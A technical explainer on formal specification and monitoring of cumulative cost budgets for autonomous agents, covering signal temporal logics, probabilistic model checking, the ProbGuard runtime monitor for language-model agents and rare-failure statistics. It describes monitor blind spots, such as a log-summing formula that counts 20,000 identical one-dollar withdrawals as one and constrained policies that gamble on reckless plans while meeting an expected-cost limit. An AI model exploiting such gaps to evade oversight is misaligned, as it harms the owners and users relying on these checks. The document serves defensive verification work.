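An agent that runs a power grid or an insulin pump acts on quantities that vary continuously, and the harm depends on how long a voltage or a blood-sugar level stays out of range. If cost accrues at a rate $c(t)$, the running total becomes an integral, and a budget reads

$$\int_0^t c(u)\,du \le B \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The two logics engineers mostly use for such systems measure time in seconds instead of steps, but neither has an operator for this integral.

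### Deadlines, signals and a score

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. With times in milliseconds, the rule that an airbag must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{heavyBraking} \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathit{airbag}).$$

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds conditions on real-valued signals, such as $v \ge 80$ for a car's speed $v$.

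An STL formula gives each signal a robustness score, which measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates the formula. The condition $x \ge c$ scores $x - c$. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval and "eventually" takes the highest. The formula holds if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. If the car peaks at 100 km/h in the first ten seconds, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(v \ge 80)$ scores 20, so the formula would still hold if every speed reading were off by 19 km/h.

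"Always" and "eventually" each depend on one extreme moment, so they cannot limit total exposure. Suppose a worker may breathe a solvent above concentration $L$ for at most 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The formula $\mathbf{G}(x \le L)$ fails after one second above $L$, and $\mathbf{F}(x \le L)$ holds if the concentration is at most $L$ for a single second. Combining them as $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}(x \le L)$, with times in minutes, rules out any single exposure of more than 15 minutes. But if the worker gets one minute of clean air after every 15 minutes above $L$, the formula holds and the total exposure is seven and a half hours.

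### Four ways to add up

Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn introduced duration calculus in 1991. Its formulas describe intervals instead of moments. The symbol $\ell$ stands for the length of an interval, and $\int P$ for the total time within it during which $P$ holds. The standard example is a gas burner that may leak for at most a twentieth of any interval of 60 seconds or more:

$$\ell \ge 60 \to 20 \textstyle\int \mathit{Leak} \le \ell.$$

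Two simpler rules about individual leaks are enough to guarantee this cumulative limit: every leak stops within one second, and at least 30 seconds pass between leaks. The tightest case is three one-second leaks, which take at least 63 seconds with the two gaps between them. The limit allows 3.15 seconds of leakage in that time, and the three leaks total 3 seconds.

Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2021), in *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates*, add integrals to STL. At time $t$, their integral predicate requires

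$$\int_{t+a}^{t+b} g(x(u))\,du \ge c,$$

where the designer chooses the function $g$, and negative values of $a$ and $b$ refer to the past. The score is the integral minus $c$. In discrete time the integral becomes a sum. An upper limit is the negation of a lower one.

The choice of $g$ determines whether low values can offset high ones. If the limit is on the integral of blood sugar over a day, a patient who spends half the day at 40 mg/dL and half at 300 averages 170, which looks acceptable although both levels are dangerous. With $g(x) = \max(x - 180, 0)$, only the excess above 180 counts, so low readings cannot offset it.

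Another approach, taken by Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, is to average the score over time. Their averaged "eventually" takes the best score reached by each moment of the interval and averages these values. It averages positive and negative scores separately, so that good periods cannot cancel bad ones. If *airbag* scores 1 when the bag is open and −1 otherwise, then over a 10-millisecond interval, opening after 1 millisecond scores 0.9 and opening after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001. The ordinary "eventually" scores both 1. The averaged version gives earlier events higher scores, but it does not measure exposure, because a condition that holds only for a moment still counts for the rest of the interval.

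The most direct solution is the cumulative-time operator that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (CT-STL). It applies to signals sampled at regular steps. The formula $\mathbf{C}^{\tau}_{I}\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ is true for at least $\tau$ steps within the interval $I$, whether or not those steps are consecutive. To limit the time in a bad state to $\tau'$ out of $N$ steps, one requires at least $N - \tau'$ steps outside it.

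The score of $\mathbf{C}^{\tau}_{I}\,\varphi$ is the $\tau$-th largest score of $\varphi$ in the interval. If that score is positive, then at least $\tau$ steps satisfy $\varphi$. One of the paper's examples is the formula $\mathbf{C}^{4}_{[2,8]}(x > 1)$, which requires $x$ to exceed 1 on at least four of the seven steps from 2 to 8:

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
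| Signal A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Score of $x > 1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Signal B | 2 | −3 | −4 | 7 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Score of $x > 1$ | 1 | −4 | −5 | 6 | −6 | −2 | −1 |

Signal A exceeds 1 on six steps, so the formula holds. Its scores in descending order are 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, so the fourth-largest is 3. (The paper prints 4 by mistake. Lowering the whole signal by 3.5 would leave only three steps above 1, and the formula would fail.) Signal B exceeds 1 on only two steps, and its fourth-largest score is −2.

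Duration calculus can express cumulative time, although Chen and colleagues write that they know of no other temporal logic that can. They also note that Signal Convolution Logic, another extension of STL, can do so with a suitable choice of weights. In discrete time, even plain STL can require that a condition hold at four steps out of seven, by listing all 35 sets of four steps. The new operator is useful because such lists soon become too long to be practical.

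The operator counts time and ignores severity, so a voltage just above a threshold counts the same as one far above it. An integral accounts for severity but allows a short extreme exposure in place of a long mild one. A specification can approximate the right trade-off by setting a separate time limit for each of several thresholds.

### Voltage and blood sugar

IEEE Standard 1547-2018, which covers small generators connected to a power grid, does exactly this. Voltage may never exceed twice its nominal peak. Within any one-minute window, it may exceed 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for at most 3 milliseconds, and 1.3 times for at most 16 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, and the 1.7 limit becomes

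$$\mathbf{C}^{600000-16}_{[0,600000]}\,(v < 1.7).$$

Written as a plain list of cases, this one limit would need about $10^{79}$ of them.

Chen and colleagues' monitor reads the signal as it arrives and keeps the range of scores that are still possible. Once the whole range is negative, a violation is certain. In a simulated grid with two short circuits in the first 0.07 seconds, the monitor reached this point after 0.072 seconds. For a signal without overvoltage, it could confirm compliance only near the end, because a few milliseconds are enough to break the limits. Over 100 simulated traces, stopping as soon as the verdict was certain cut simulation time for the full requirement from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds, and the monitor itself used 200. (The formula printed with this experiment has a window of 60,000 steps, which is only six seconds.)

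Their other case study concerns an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. Over a day, the patient must spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, less than 25% above 180, and at least 70% in between. One simulated patient had episodes above 180 lasting 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The first two total 300 minutes, within the 360 that make up 25% of a day, but the third raises the total to 380. The monitor detected the violation at about 20:55. For the three limits together, the monitor took 92 seconds to process 100 simulated days and saved only 1.5 seconds of simulation. It is therefore useless for speeding up these simulations, but a real patient's device could easily handle one second of computation per day.

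### What monitoring, searching and planning can prove

Monitoring gives a definite verdict on one record. If every interval in a formula is bounded, a record of bounded length is enough to decide it. For example, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}(x \ge 0)$ needs a record of 9 time units. The verdict covers only the sampled values, so a glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes can miss a short dip between two readings.

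Before deployment, engineers look for violations by falsification, which means searching for inputs that make a simulation model break the formula. The search program simulates the system on one input, computes the robustness score, and then looks for an input with a lower score. A score below zero proves that the model can violate the specification, but a failed search does not prove that the model always satisfies it, however long the search ran. The method does not need the model's equations, so it works for models too large or too opaque for exact verification.

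How well the search works depends on how informative the score is. Akazaki and Hasuo searched for inputs to a model of a car's automatic transmission that would keep the engine below 2,000 revolutions per minute for 40 seconds. The search succeeded in 32 of 100 runs with the plain formula and in 81 with the averaged one. On a harder task, shifting into fourth gear within four seconds, it succeeded in none of 20 runs with the plain formula and in 17 with the averaged one. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model to do the search.

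A planner can also build a trajectory that satisfies the formula from the start. Buyukkocak and colleagues translate the formula into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $S$ be the sum that replaces the integral, $M$ a very large number and $z$ a variable that is either 0 or 1. The two constraints

$$S - c \ge M(z - 1), \qquad S - c \le M z$$

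force $S \ge c$ when $z = 1$ and $S \le c$ when $z = 0$. Further linear constraints combine these variables for "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", and the program requires the variable for the whole formula to be 1. In their example, a robot that observes wildlife has to stay in a region for six seconds and travel at least two metres in each direction while it is there.

A solution proves that the planned trajectory satisfies the formula in the model. If the solver shows that no solution exists, no plan of that length can satisfy it. Neither result covers a gust of wind that the model leaves out, or what happens between the planner's one-second steps. More steps require more integer variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, likewise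 stress the trade-offs between a faithful model, a tractable computation and a strong guarantee.

### When cost accrues continuously

To prove that every behaviour of a continuous-time system stays within a limit, a verifier needs a model with real-valued time. A timed automaton has finitely many locations and some clocks. The clocks all run at the same speed, and transitions can test and reset them. A priced timed automaton also adds cost at a fixed rate in each location and a fixed amount at each transition. A verifier can group the infinitely many clock values into finitely many regions, within each of which the system behaves alike.

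*Quantitative Analysis of Real-Time Systems Using Priced Timed Automata* gives an example in which an agent waits for a time $t$ between 0 and 2, then follows one of two branches with total costs $21 - 5t$ and $9 + 4t$. If the agent picks the branch, the lowest cost is 9, at $t = 0$. When there is no opponent, the best times are always at or arbitrarily close to whole numbers, so the verifier can search a finite graph. If the environment picks the branch, the agent minimizes its worst-case cost by waiting until $t = 4/3$, when both branches cost $14\tfrac{1}{3}$. The whole-number method then fails, and with three clocks, computing the best strategy is undecidable in general.

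All these methods require that cost never influences the run. A budget gate violates this requirement because it blocks actions based on the total so far. A gate that tests the total time spent in a harmful state needs a clock that can be paused, and with such clocks even whether the system can reach a given state is undecidable in general.

Model checking is harder still for temporal logics with cost limits. Bouyer, Larsen and Markey (2008), in *Model Checking One-clock Priced Timed Automata*, mapped the boundary of decidability for CTL and MTL with such limits on their operators. Weighted MTL, the version of MTL with these limits, can require that a repair follow a fault before the accumulated cost reaches 47.

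| Logic | Clocks | Costs | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL with cost limits | 1 | any number, whole-number rates | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| CTL with cost limits | 3 | whole-number rates | undecidable |
| Weighted MTL | 1 | one, with rates 0 and 1 | decidable, but extremely slow at worst |
| Weighted MTL | 1 | one, with other rates | undecidable |
| Weighted MTL | 1 | two, with rates 0 and 1 | undecidable |
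| Weighted MTL | 2 | one, with rates 0 and 1 | undecidable |

The results for weighted MTL apply to finite runs, with formulas evaluated only when the system's state changes. If formulas are also evaluated at every moment in between, even plain MTL is undecidable.

One reason for the difficulty is that a real number has infinitely many digits, which a system can use as memory. In one of Bouyer and colleagues' examples, requiring a cost of exactly 4 between two locations shifts the binary digits of the clock's value by one place, so a nested formula can test them one at a time.

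Discrete time removes this memory. If time advances in fixed steps, each step has a whole-number cost and every interval is bounded, a verifier can store the sums in the state, as with the bounded windows described earlier. For costs that arise at transitions, Bouyer and colleagues use the capped counter from the network example. The verification is sound for the physical system only if the verifier assigns each step the highest cost that could accrue during it.

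### Sums over logged events

Software agents produce logs of events, such as payments and deletions, instead of signals. Each event carries data, and a limit usually applies to each user or account separately. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, built a logic for such rules by adding sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums to metric first-order temporal logic, which extends MTL with variables for data. Their leading example forbids any user from withdrawing more than $10,000 within 31 days:

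$$\mathbf{G}\ \forall u, s.\ [\mathrm{SUM}_a\ a.\ \mathbf{P}_{[0,31)}\,\mathit{withdraw}(u,a)](s;u) \to s \le 10000.$$

The operator $\mathbf{P}_{[0,31)}$ means "at some time in the past 31 days", $a$ is the amount, and the final $u$ groups the sum by user, so one formula covers every user, including those who first appear later. For AI agents, the sum should be grouped by the protected account or network, as with any budget.

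The monitor reads the log in order and updates its tables. Basin and colleagues found their prototype faster than the database PostgreSQL and slower than the stream processor STREAM, though within a factor of ten. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes the monitor for the underlying logic and refers to the extension with sums. Klaedtke (2024) built the monitor *POLÍMON* to accept events that arrive out of order, which can happen when several machines write the log.

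Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language-model agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis et al., 2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, among other tools, to study recorded tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. *AgentLTL* (2026) also treats tool calls as events, but it checks their order, not their totals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary past-time logic cannot directly limit a rate over a rolling window, and recommends first-order logic with aggregation or a stream-processing language.

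A sum over a log can be wrong if the log doesn't distinguish between separate events. In one of Basin and colleagues' examples, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 dollars on one day and 3 dollars again three days later. The formula above gives a total of 12, not 15, because it counts two withdrawals with the same user and amount as one. If an agent made 20,000 one-dollar withdrawals as the same user within the 31 days, the formula would give a total of one dollar. Giving every event a unique identifier and including it in the formula corrects the total.

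## Cumulative cost in probabilistic model checking

A sum over a log covers only what an agent has already done. Before deployment, the owner wants to know what total to expect and how likely a bad total is. Probabilistic model checkers can compute both from a model that includes a probability for every step. The model can be an MDP or, if the policy is already fixed, a Markov chain. The best-known checkers are PRISM and Storm.

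### Probabilities and expected costs as queries

Both tools build on probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. It replaces the "on every trajectory" and "on some trajectory" of CTL with a probability. For example, the formula

`P<=0.01 [ F<=1000 "outage" ]`

holds in a state if the probability of an outage within the next 1,000 steps is at most 0.01. In an MDP this probability depends on the policy, so the checker compares the limit with the highest probability over all policies. Writing `Pmax=?` instead of `P<=0.01` returns the number itself.

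PCTL can count steps but not costs. PRISM and Storm therefore attach numbers to states and actions and add an operator R for their expected total. The R stands for "reward", and PRISM's *Costs and rewards* explains that the tool uses this word even for quantities one wants to keep small. With a reward structure called "changes" that counts changed settings, the main queries are:

| Query | Result: the highest value over all policies of … |
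|---|---|
| `R{"changes"}max=? [ C<=1000 ]` | the expected number of changes in the first 1,000 steps |
| `R{"changes"}max=? [ F "done" ]` | the expected number of changes until the agent finishes |
| `R{"changes"}max=? [ C ]` | the expected number of changes over the whole run |
| `R{"changes"}max=? [ LRA ]` | the long-run average number of changes per step |

The last query uses the notation in Storm's *Properties*. PRISM writes `S` for the long-run average. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, it supports this only for Markov chains. Replacing `max=?` with `<=50` makes a query check that the value is at most 50 instead of computing the maximum.

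### Goals the agent may never reach

For the query with `F "done"`, PRISM defines the expected cost as infinite whenever the probability of reaching `"done"` is below 1. Suppose an agent changes three settings, then finishes with probability 0.999 and otherwise waits forever for a reply. No run accumulates a cost above 3, but the query returns infinity. In an MDP, the maximum expected cost is infinite if any policy has a positive probability of never reaching the goal, and an agent that is free to wait usually has such a policy.

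The convention makes sense when the cost is time, because a run that never finishes takes forever. When the cost is harm, it rejects harmless agents. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) also treats the alternative, which adds up whatever costs an unfinished run incurs. The query with `C` does the same and returns 3 here.

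The query with `F "done"` also stops counting at the goal, so if the agent finishes its task and then changes all 1,000 settings, the result excludes those changes. The query with `C` includes them, but it returns infinity for any service that keeps changing settings at a steady rate. For such a service, the owner has to choose between the total over a fixed number of steps and the long-run average, which ignores early harm.

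### The expected total and the chance of exceeding a budget

All of these queries return averages over runs, and an average is not a budget. Suppose each of 100 steps has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The expected total is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. The probability that the total exceeds 20 is

$$\sum_{j=21}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{100-j} \approx 0.0008.$$

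A second agent decides once, at the start, whether to incur costs. With probability 0.1 it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and otherwise it incurs none. Its expected total is also 10, but its total exceeds 20 with probability 0.1, more than 120 times the probability for the first agent.

An expected total of $E$ guarantees only that the total reaches 21 with probability at most $E/21$, which is 0.48 for $E = 10$. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.0008 this way, the owner would have to limit the expected total to 0.017, and neither agent meets that limit. Limiting the probability of exceeding the budget does not limit the expected total either. If runs that exceed the budget have probability 0.0008 and each has a cost of a million, they add 800 to the expected total.

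Storm can compute the probability of staying within the budget directly:

`Pmin=? [ F{"changes"}<=20 "done" ]`

This is the lowest probability, over all policies, that the agent finishes with at most 20 changes. If the agent with independent steps finishes after step 100, the result is 0.9992. A run that never finishes counts as a failure even if it is harmless, so the label "done" should cover every safe way of stopping.

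### Equations for the expected cost

For a Markov chain, the expected cost until the goal has one unknown $x(s)$ per state. It is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere

$$x(s) = c(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x(s').$$

If an agent tries to restart a server until it succeeds, and each attempt costs 1 and works with probability 0.2, then the expected total cost $x$ satisfies $x = 1 + 0.8x$, so $x = 5$. In an MDP, the right-hand side becomes a maximum over actions, and linear programming finds the solution in polynomial time.

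For large models, the tools usually use value iteration because it scales better. It sets every $x(s)$ to 0 and repeatedly recomputes all values from the equation. For the server, the values are 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on, approaching 5. The iteration usually stops when a round changes no value by more than some tolerance, such as $10^{-6}$.

With discounting, this rule can be made safe, because each round shrinks the error by a known factor. Without it, a small change can also mean that the values are still far off and moving slowly. Suppose an agent breaks a setting with probability $10^{-7}$ per step, and its owner retires it with probability $10^{-9}$ per step. The equation is

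$$x = 10^{-7} + (1 - 10^{-9})\,x,$$

so the expected number of broken settings is 100. The first round raises $x$ from 0 to $10^{-7}$, which is below the tolerance, so a plain implementation stops there and reports 0.0000001. If it compares relative changes instead, it stops after about a million rounds and reports 0.1. Since the values climb from zero, the error is always an underestimate of harm.

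This error has occurred in real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ on a problem where the correct probability is 0.75, and both returned 0.7248. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues got about 0.19 from PRISM on a model with 41 states, where the correct answer is 0.5. Errors were usually smaller on standard benchmarks, where 67 of 294 results were off by more than $10^{-6}$ and two by more than $10^{-3}$. But the result for a realistic model of an error handler was 0.33 instead of 0.69.

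Haddad and Monmege developed interval iteration for probabilities in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*. It fixes the stopping rule by running the same computation twice, once from values that are certainly too low and once from values that are certainly too high, and stopping when the two results nearly agree. For probabilities, 0 and 1 are safe starting values. Expected costs have no obvious upper limit, so Baier and colleagues derive one from how often a run can return to each state. On Quatmann and Katoen's small example, interval iteration took about 300,000 rounds.

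*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tries to prove the guess. If applying the equation once raises none of the guessed values, they are all true upper bounds. In the example of the broken settings, a guess of 100 passes this test and a guess of 0.1 fails. Chatterjee and colleagues turned such tests into certificates for a separate checking program. They proved that program correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, so a user with a certificate does not have to trust the model checker.

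### Unfolding the budget

To find the probability of staying within a budget, the checker unfolds the model into the same pairs $(s, r)$ of state and remaining budget that the gate uses. It then computes the probability of reaching the goal before $r$ falls below zero. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example in which the best action depends on $r$. The agent has a budget of 5 and takes a first step that costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

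| Policy | Probability of staying within 5 | Expected total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the certain cost | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Always the gamble | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Certain cost after a 1, gamble after a 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 9 |

The policy with the lowest expected total breaks the budget twice as often as the policy least likely to break it. However, the latter ends with a total of 9 in a quarter of its runs, because minimizing the probability of a breach ignores the size of the breach. Conditional value-at-risk, the average cost in a given worst fraction of cases, does depend on the size.

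The extra copies of each state make the running time grow exponentially with the number of digits in $B$. Haase and Kiefer studied how far this growth can be avoided. They considered any condition built from inequalities on the total cost, the simplest being a budget, and assumed that every run reaches the goal with probability 1.

| Model | Expected total | Probability that the total meets a condition |
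|---|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | polynomial time | PP-complete |
| Markov chain | polynomial time | in PSPACE, PosSLP-hard |
| MDP without loops | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP | polynomial time | EXP-complete |

PP contains the problems that a randomised polynomial-time program can answer correctly with probability above one half, by however small a margin, and it includes all of NP. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications computes a positive number. EXP-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. The two results for models without loops hold even for a plain budget, but Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is easier than EXP for a plain budget on a general MDP. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey,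 2016) later improved the upper bound for Markov chains, which makes it unlikely that the problem is PSPACE-hard for them.

These results matter little for a budget of 50 changes, but they matter for a budget of a million dollars counted in cents. Since the remaining budget never rises, a program can solve the copies in order of increasing $r$, starting from $r = 0$, without storing them all. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) gives algorithms that avoid building the unfolded model. A search over $B$ then finds the smallest budget that suffices with at least a given probability. For example, if each of 100 independent steps has probability 0.1 of costing 1, the smallest budget that suffices with probability at least 0.999 is 20.

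### Constrained MDPs and policies that gamble

In practice, the owner wants useful work as well as limited harm, which calls for a constrained MDP with a limit on the expected cost. PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* gives the example

`multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"energy"}<=1.45 [ C ])`,

which returns the shortest expected time among policies whose expected energy use is at most 1.45. The standard method is a linear program whose unknowns are $y(s,a)$, the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these unknowns, so the program takes polynomial time. The solution may randomise, choosing each action in proportion to its $y(s,a)$.

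Because everything is linear, the program treats a small certain harm and a small chance of a huge harm as interchangeable. Suppose the network agent has three plans, and the limit on the expected number of changed settings is 10:

| Plan | Useful work | Settings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1.05 | 10 |
| Reckless | 10 | 1,000 |

Always following the moderate plan meets the limit and yields 1.05. Following the reckless plan with probability 0.01 and the careful plan otherwise also makes 10 changes in expectation, but yields $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09$. The best policy under the constraint is therefore harmless in 99 runs out of 100 and changes every setting on the network in the other one. A verifier would correctly confirm that this policy meets the specification.

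Banning randomised policies does not help if the agent can tie its choice to an irrelevant event, such as the last two digits of a request's arrival time. Only a gate at 50 changes rules out the reckless plan. The owner can instead unfold the counter and limit the probability of more than 50 changes, but a limit of 0.001 still allows the agent to follow the plan in one run out of 1,000.

With several objectives, a checker can also compute the whole trade-off between them. Storm returns a Pareto curve, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without making another worse. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such conflicts with a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the highest chance of winning picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, while a policy aimed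 at cherries does so with probability 0.91. For probability limits on several budgets at once, the method in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) merges equivalent states while unfolding, but the model can still grow exponentially.

### Learning the model from an agent's runs

These methods require known probabilities. Nobody knows them for an agent built on a language model, so researchers have begun to estimate them from recorded runs. Only one of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* deals with probabilistic safety. That study describes ProbGuard, a monitor first presented as Pro2Guard (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

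ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes/no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for longer than the permitted time. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one combination of facts to another and turns the counts into a Markov chain. While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

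Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In a driving simulator, with a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned of every violation up to 15.8 seconds in advance and raised no alarms on safe drives. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds in advance but raised an alarm on every safe drive.

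These figures show that the monitor is useful, but they are not a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes between 530 and 100,000 runs per household task, but they used only 30. Suppose the 0.1 probability of a harmful step in the 100-step example was estimated from 3 harmful steps among 30 observed. A 95% confidence interval for the true probability then runs from about 0.02 to 0.27, so the expected total could be from 2 to 27, and the chance of exceeding 20 could be from almost 0 to about 0.9.

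Events that never occurred in the recorded runs are a greater problem, because plain counting gives them probability 0. For household tasks, ProbGuard instead adds 1 to the count of every possible transition. If the agent visited a state 30 times and four transitions are possible, a transition that never happened gets a probability of $1/34$, or about 0.03. The predicted probability of a rare disaster therefore depends almost entirely on this correction rather than on the data.

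The choice of facts matters as much as the number of runs. "Away for longer than permitted" is a yes/no fact, so the chain gives a robot that left one minute ago the same chance of breaking a ten-minute limit as one that left nine minutes ago. A budget would have the same problem if the only fact were "more than 50 changes". In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues added an exact countdown to the chain for rules with a deadline. An exact cost counter would work the same way, since only the agent's behaviour needs estimating, not the arithmetic. Their statistical analysis covers errors from having too few runs, but not errors from a poor choice of facts or from changes in the agent's behaviour since the recording, for example after a model update.

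Giving the checker a range for each probability can carry the uncertainty through to the result. Volk and colleagues did this for the fruit game by letting each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The players' best chance of winning, 0.63 with a fair die, then lies between 0.43 and 0.80. If an agent's limit holds at the worst end of the resulting range, it holds for every model whose probabilities lie within the given ranges.

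*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) queries the agent directly instead of estimating its behaviour. Its tool starts from an MDP of the environment, describes each reachable state to the language model in words, and records the answer as the action for that state. Storm then computes exact probabilities for the resulting policy, relative to the MDP. This works only if the language model sees only the current state. Checking a budget this way would require a separate query to the language model for each running total the agent could reach.

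## Small failure probabilities over long deployments

Model checkers use the probabilities of single steps to calculate probabilities for whole runs. When the harm is one event that must never happen, such as an agent deleting a network's only backup, a single formula is enough. The event counts as 1 and everything else as 0, so the limit on the total is 0, and the model checker calculates the probability of exceeding it.

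### From one step to a million

Suppose that each step fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The agent gets through $n$ steps without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

| Failure probability per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
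| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

An agent that takes the right action 99.99% of the time is more likely than not to fail within 10,000 steps. Keeping the total risk at 1% over a million steps requires a failure probability of about one in a hundred million per step.

Real steps are rarely independent, since an agent that has misread its instructions may fail again and again. The union bound holds regardless. If step $t$ fails with probability $p_t$, then

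$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n,$$

because a run with several failures counts once on the left and several times on the right. For $p = 0.0001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 and the exact value for independent steps is 0.00995. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 1, which says nothing. So independence hardly matters when the total risk is small, which is the case a safety guarantee cares about.

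If $p$ is an upper bound on the chance of failure at each step, whatever happened before, then the first formula gives an upper bound on the total risk even when the steps are dependent.

### Risks that add up to a finite sum

For any fixed $p$ above zero, $(1-p)^n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so failure is certain in the long run. At $p = 0.0001$, about half of runs have failed by step 6,931. A service meant to run indefinitely can have a bounded total risk only if the risk per step keeps falling.

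One suitable schedule allows a risk of $\delta/(t(t+1))$ at step $t$. Since $1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t - 1/(t+1)$, the terms cancel in a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\delta}{t(t+1)} = \delta\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right) < \delta.$$

If the risk allowed at step $t$ is $\delta/(t(t+1))$, the union bound keeps the total risk at or below $\delta$ forever. With $\delta = 0.01$, this schedule allows a risk of 0.005 at step 1, about $10^{-8}$ at step 1,000 and about $10^{-14}$ at step one million. The risk must fall fast enough for its sum to stay finite. If independent steps have risks of $\delta/t$, the sum is infinite and failure is eventually certain, though with $\delta = 0.01$ it takes about $10^{30}$ steps before failure is more likely than not.

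The same schedule applies to a system that must pass verification again after each period. If each verification wrongly passes an unsafe system with probability at most 0.01, the bound on the probability of at least one wrong pass reaches 100% after 100 periods. If the $i$-th verification instead has an error probability of at most $0.01/(i(i+1))$, the bound never exceeds 1%, but each verification needs stronger evidence than the last.

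### What clean tests can support

Suppose that an agent goes through $N$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^N$. Values of $p$ for which this is below 5% are implausible, and solving $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a test of $N$ steps has no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the per-step failure probability $p$ is about $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 steps without a failure, the bound is about 0.0003. If $p$ were that high, another 10,000 steps would include at least one failure with probability 95%. To show with 95% confidence that the total risk over a deployment is at most 1%, a failure-free test has to be about 300 times as long as the deployment, so a deployment of a million steps needs 300 million test steps. A single failure in the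 test raises the bound to about $4.7/N$.

Language models allow a shortcut, because one can compute the probability of a particular output from the model without waiting for it to appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures at a scale they did not test. Each query has an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that never produced a bad answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a billion. Over $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the risk is

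$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n),$$

which is the compounding formula with a different $p$ for each query.

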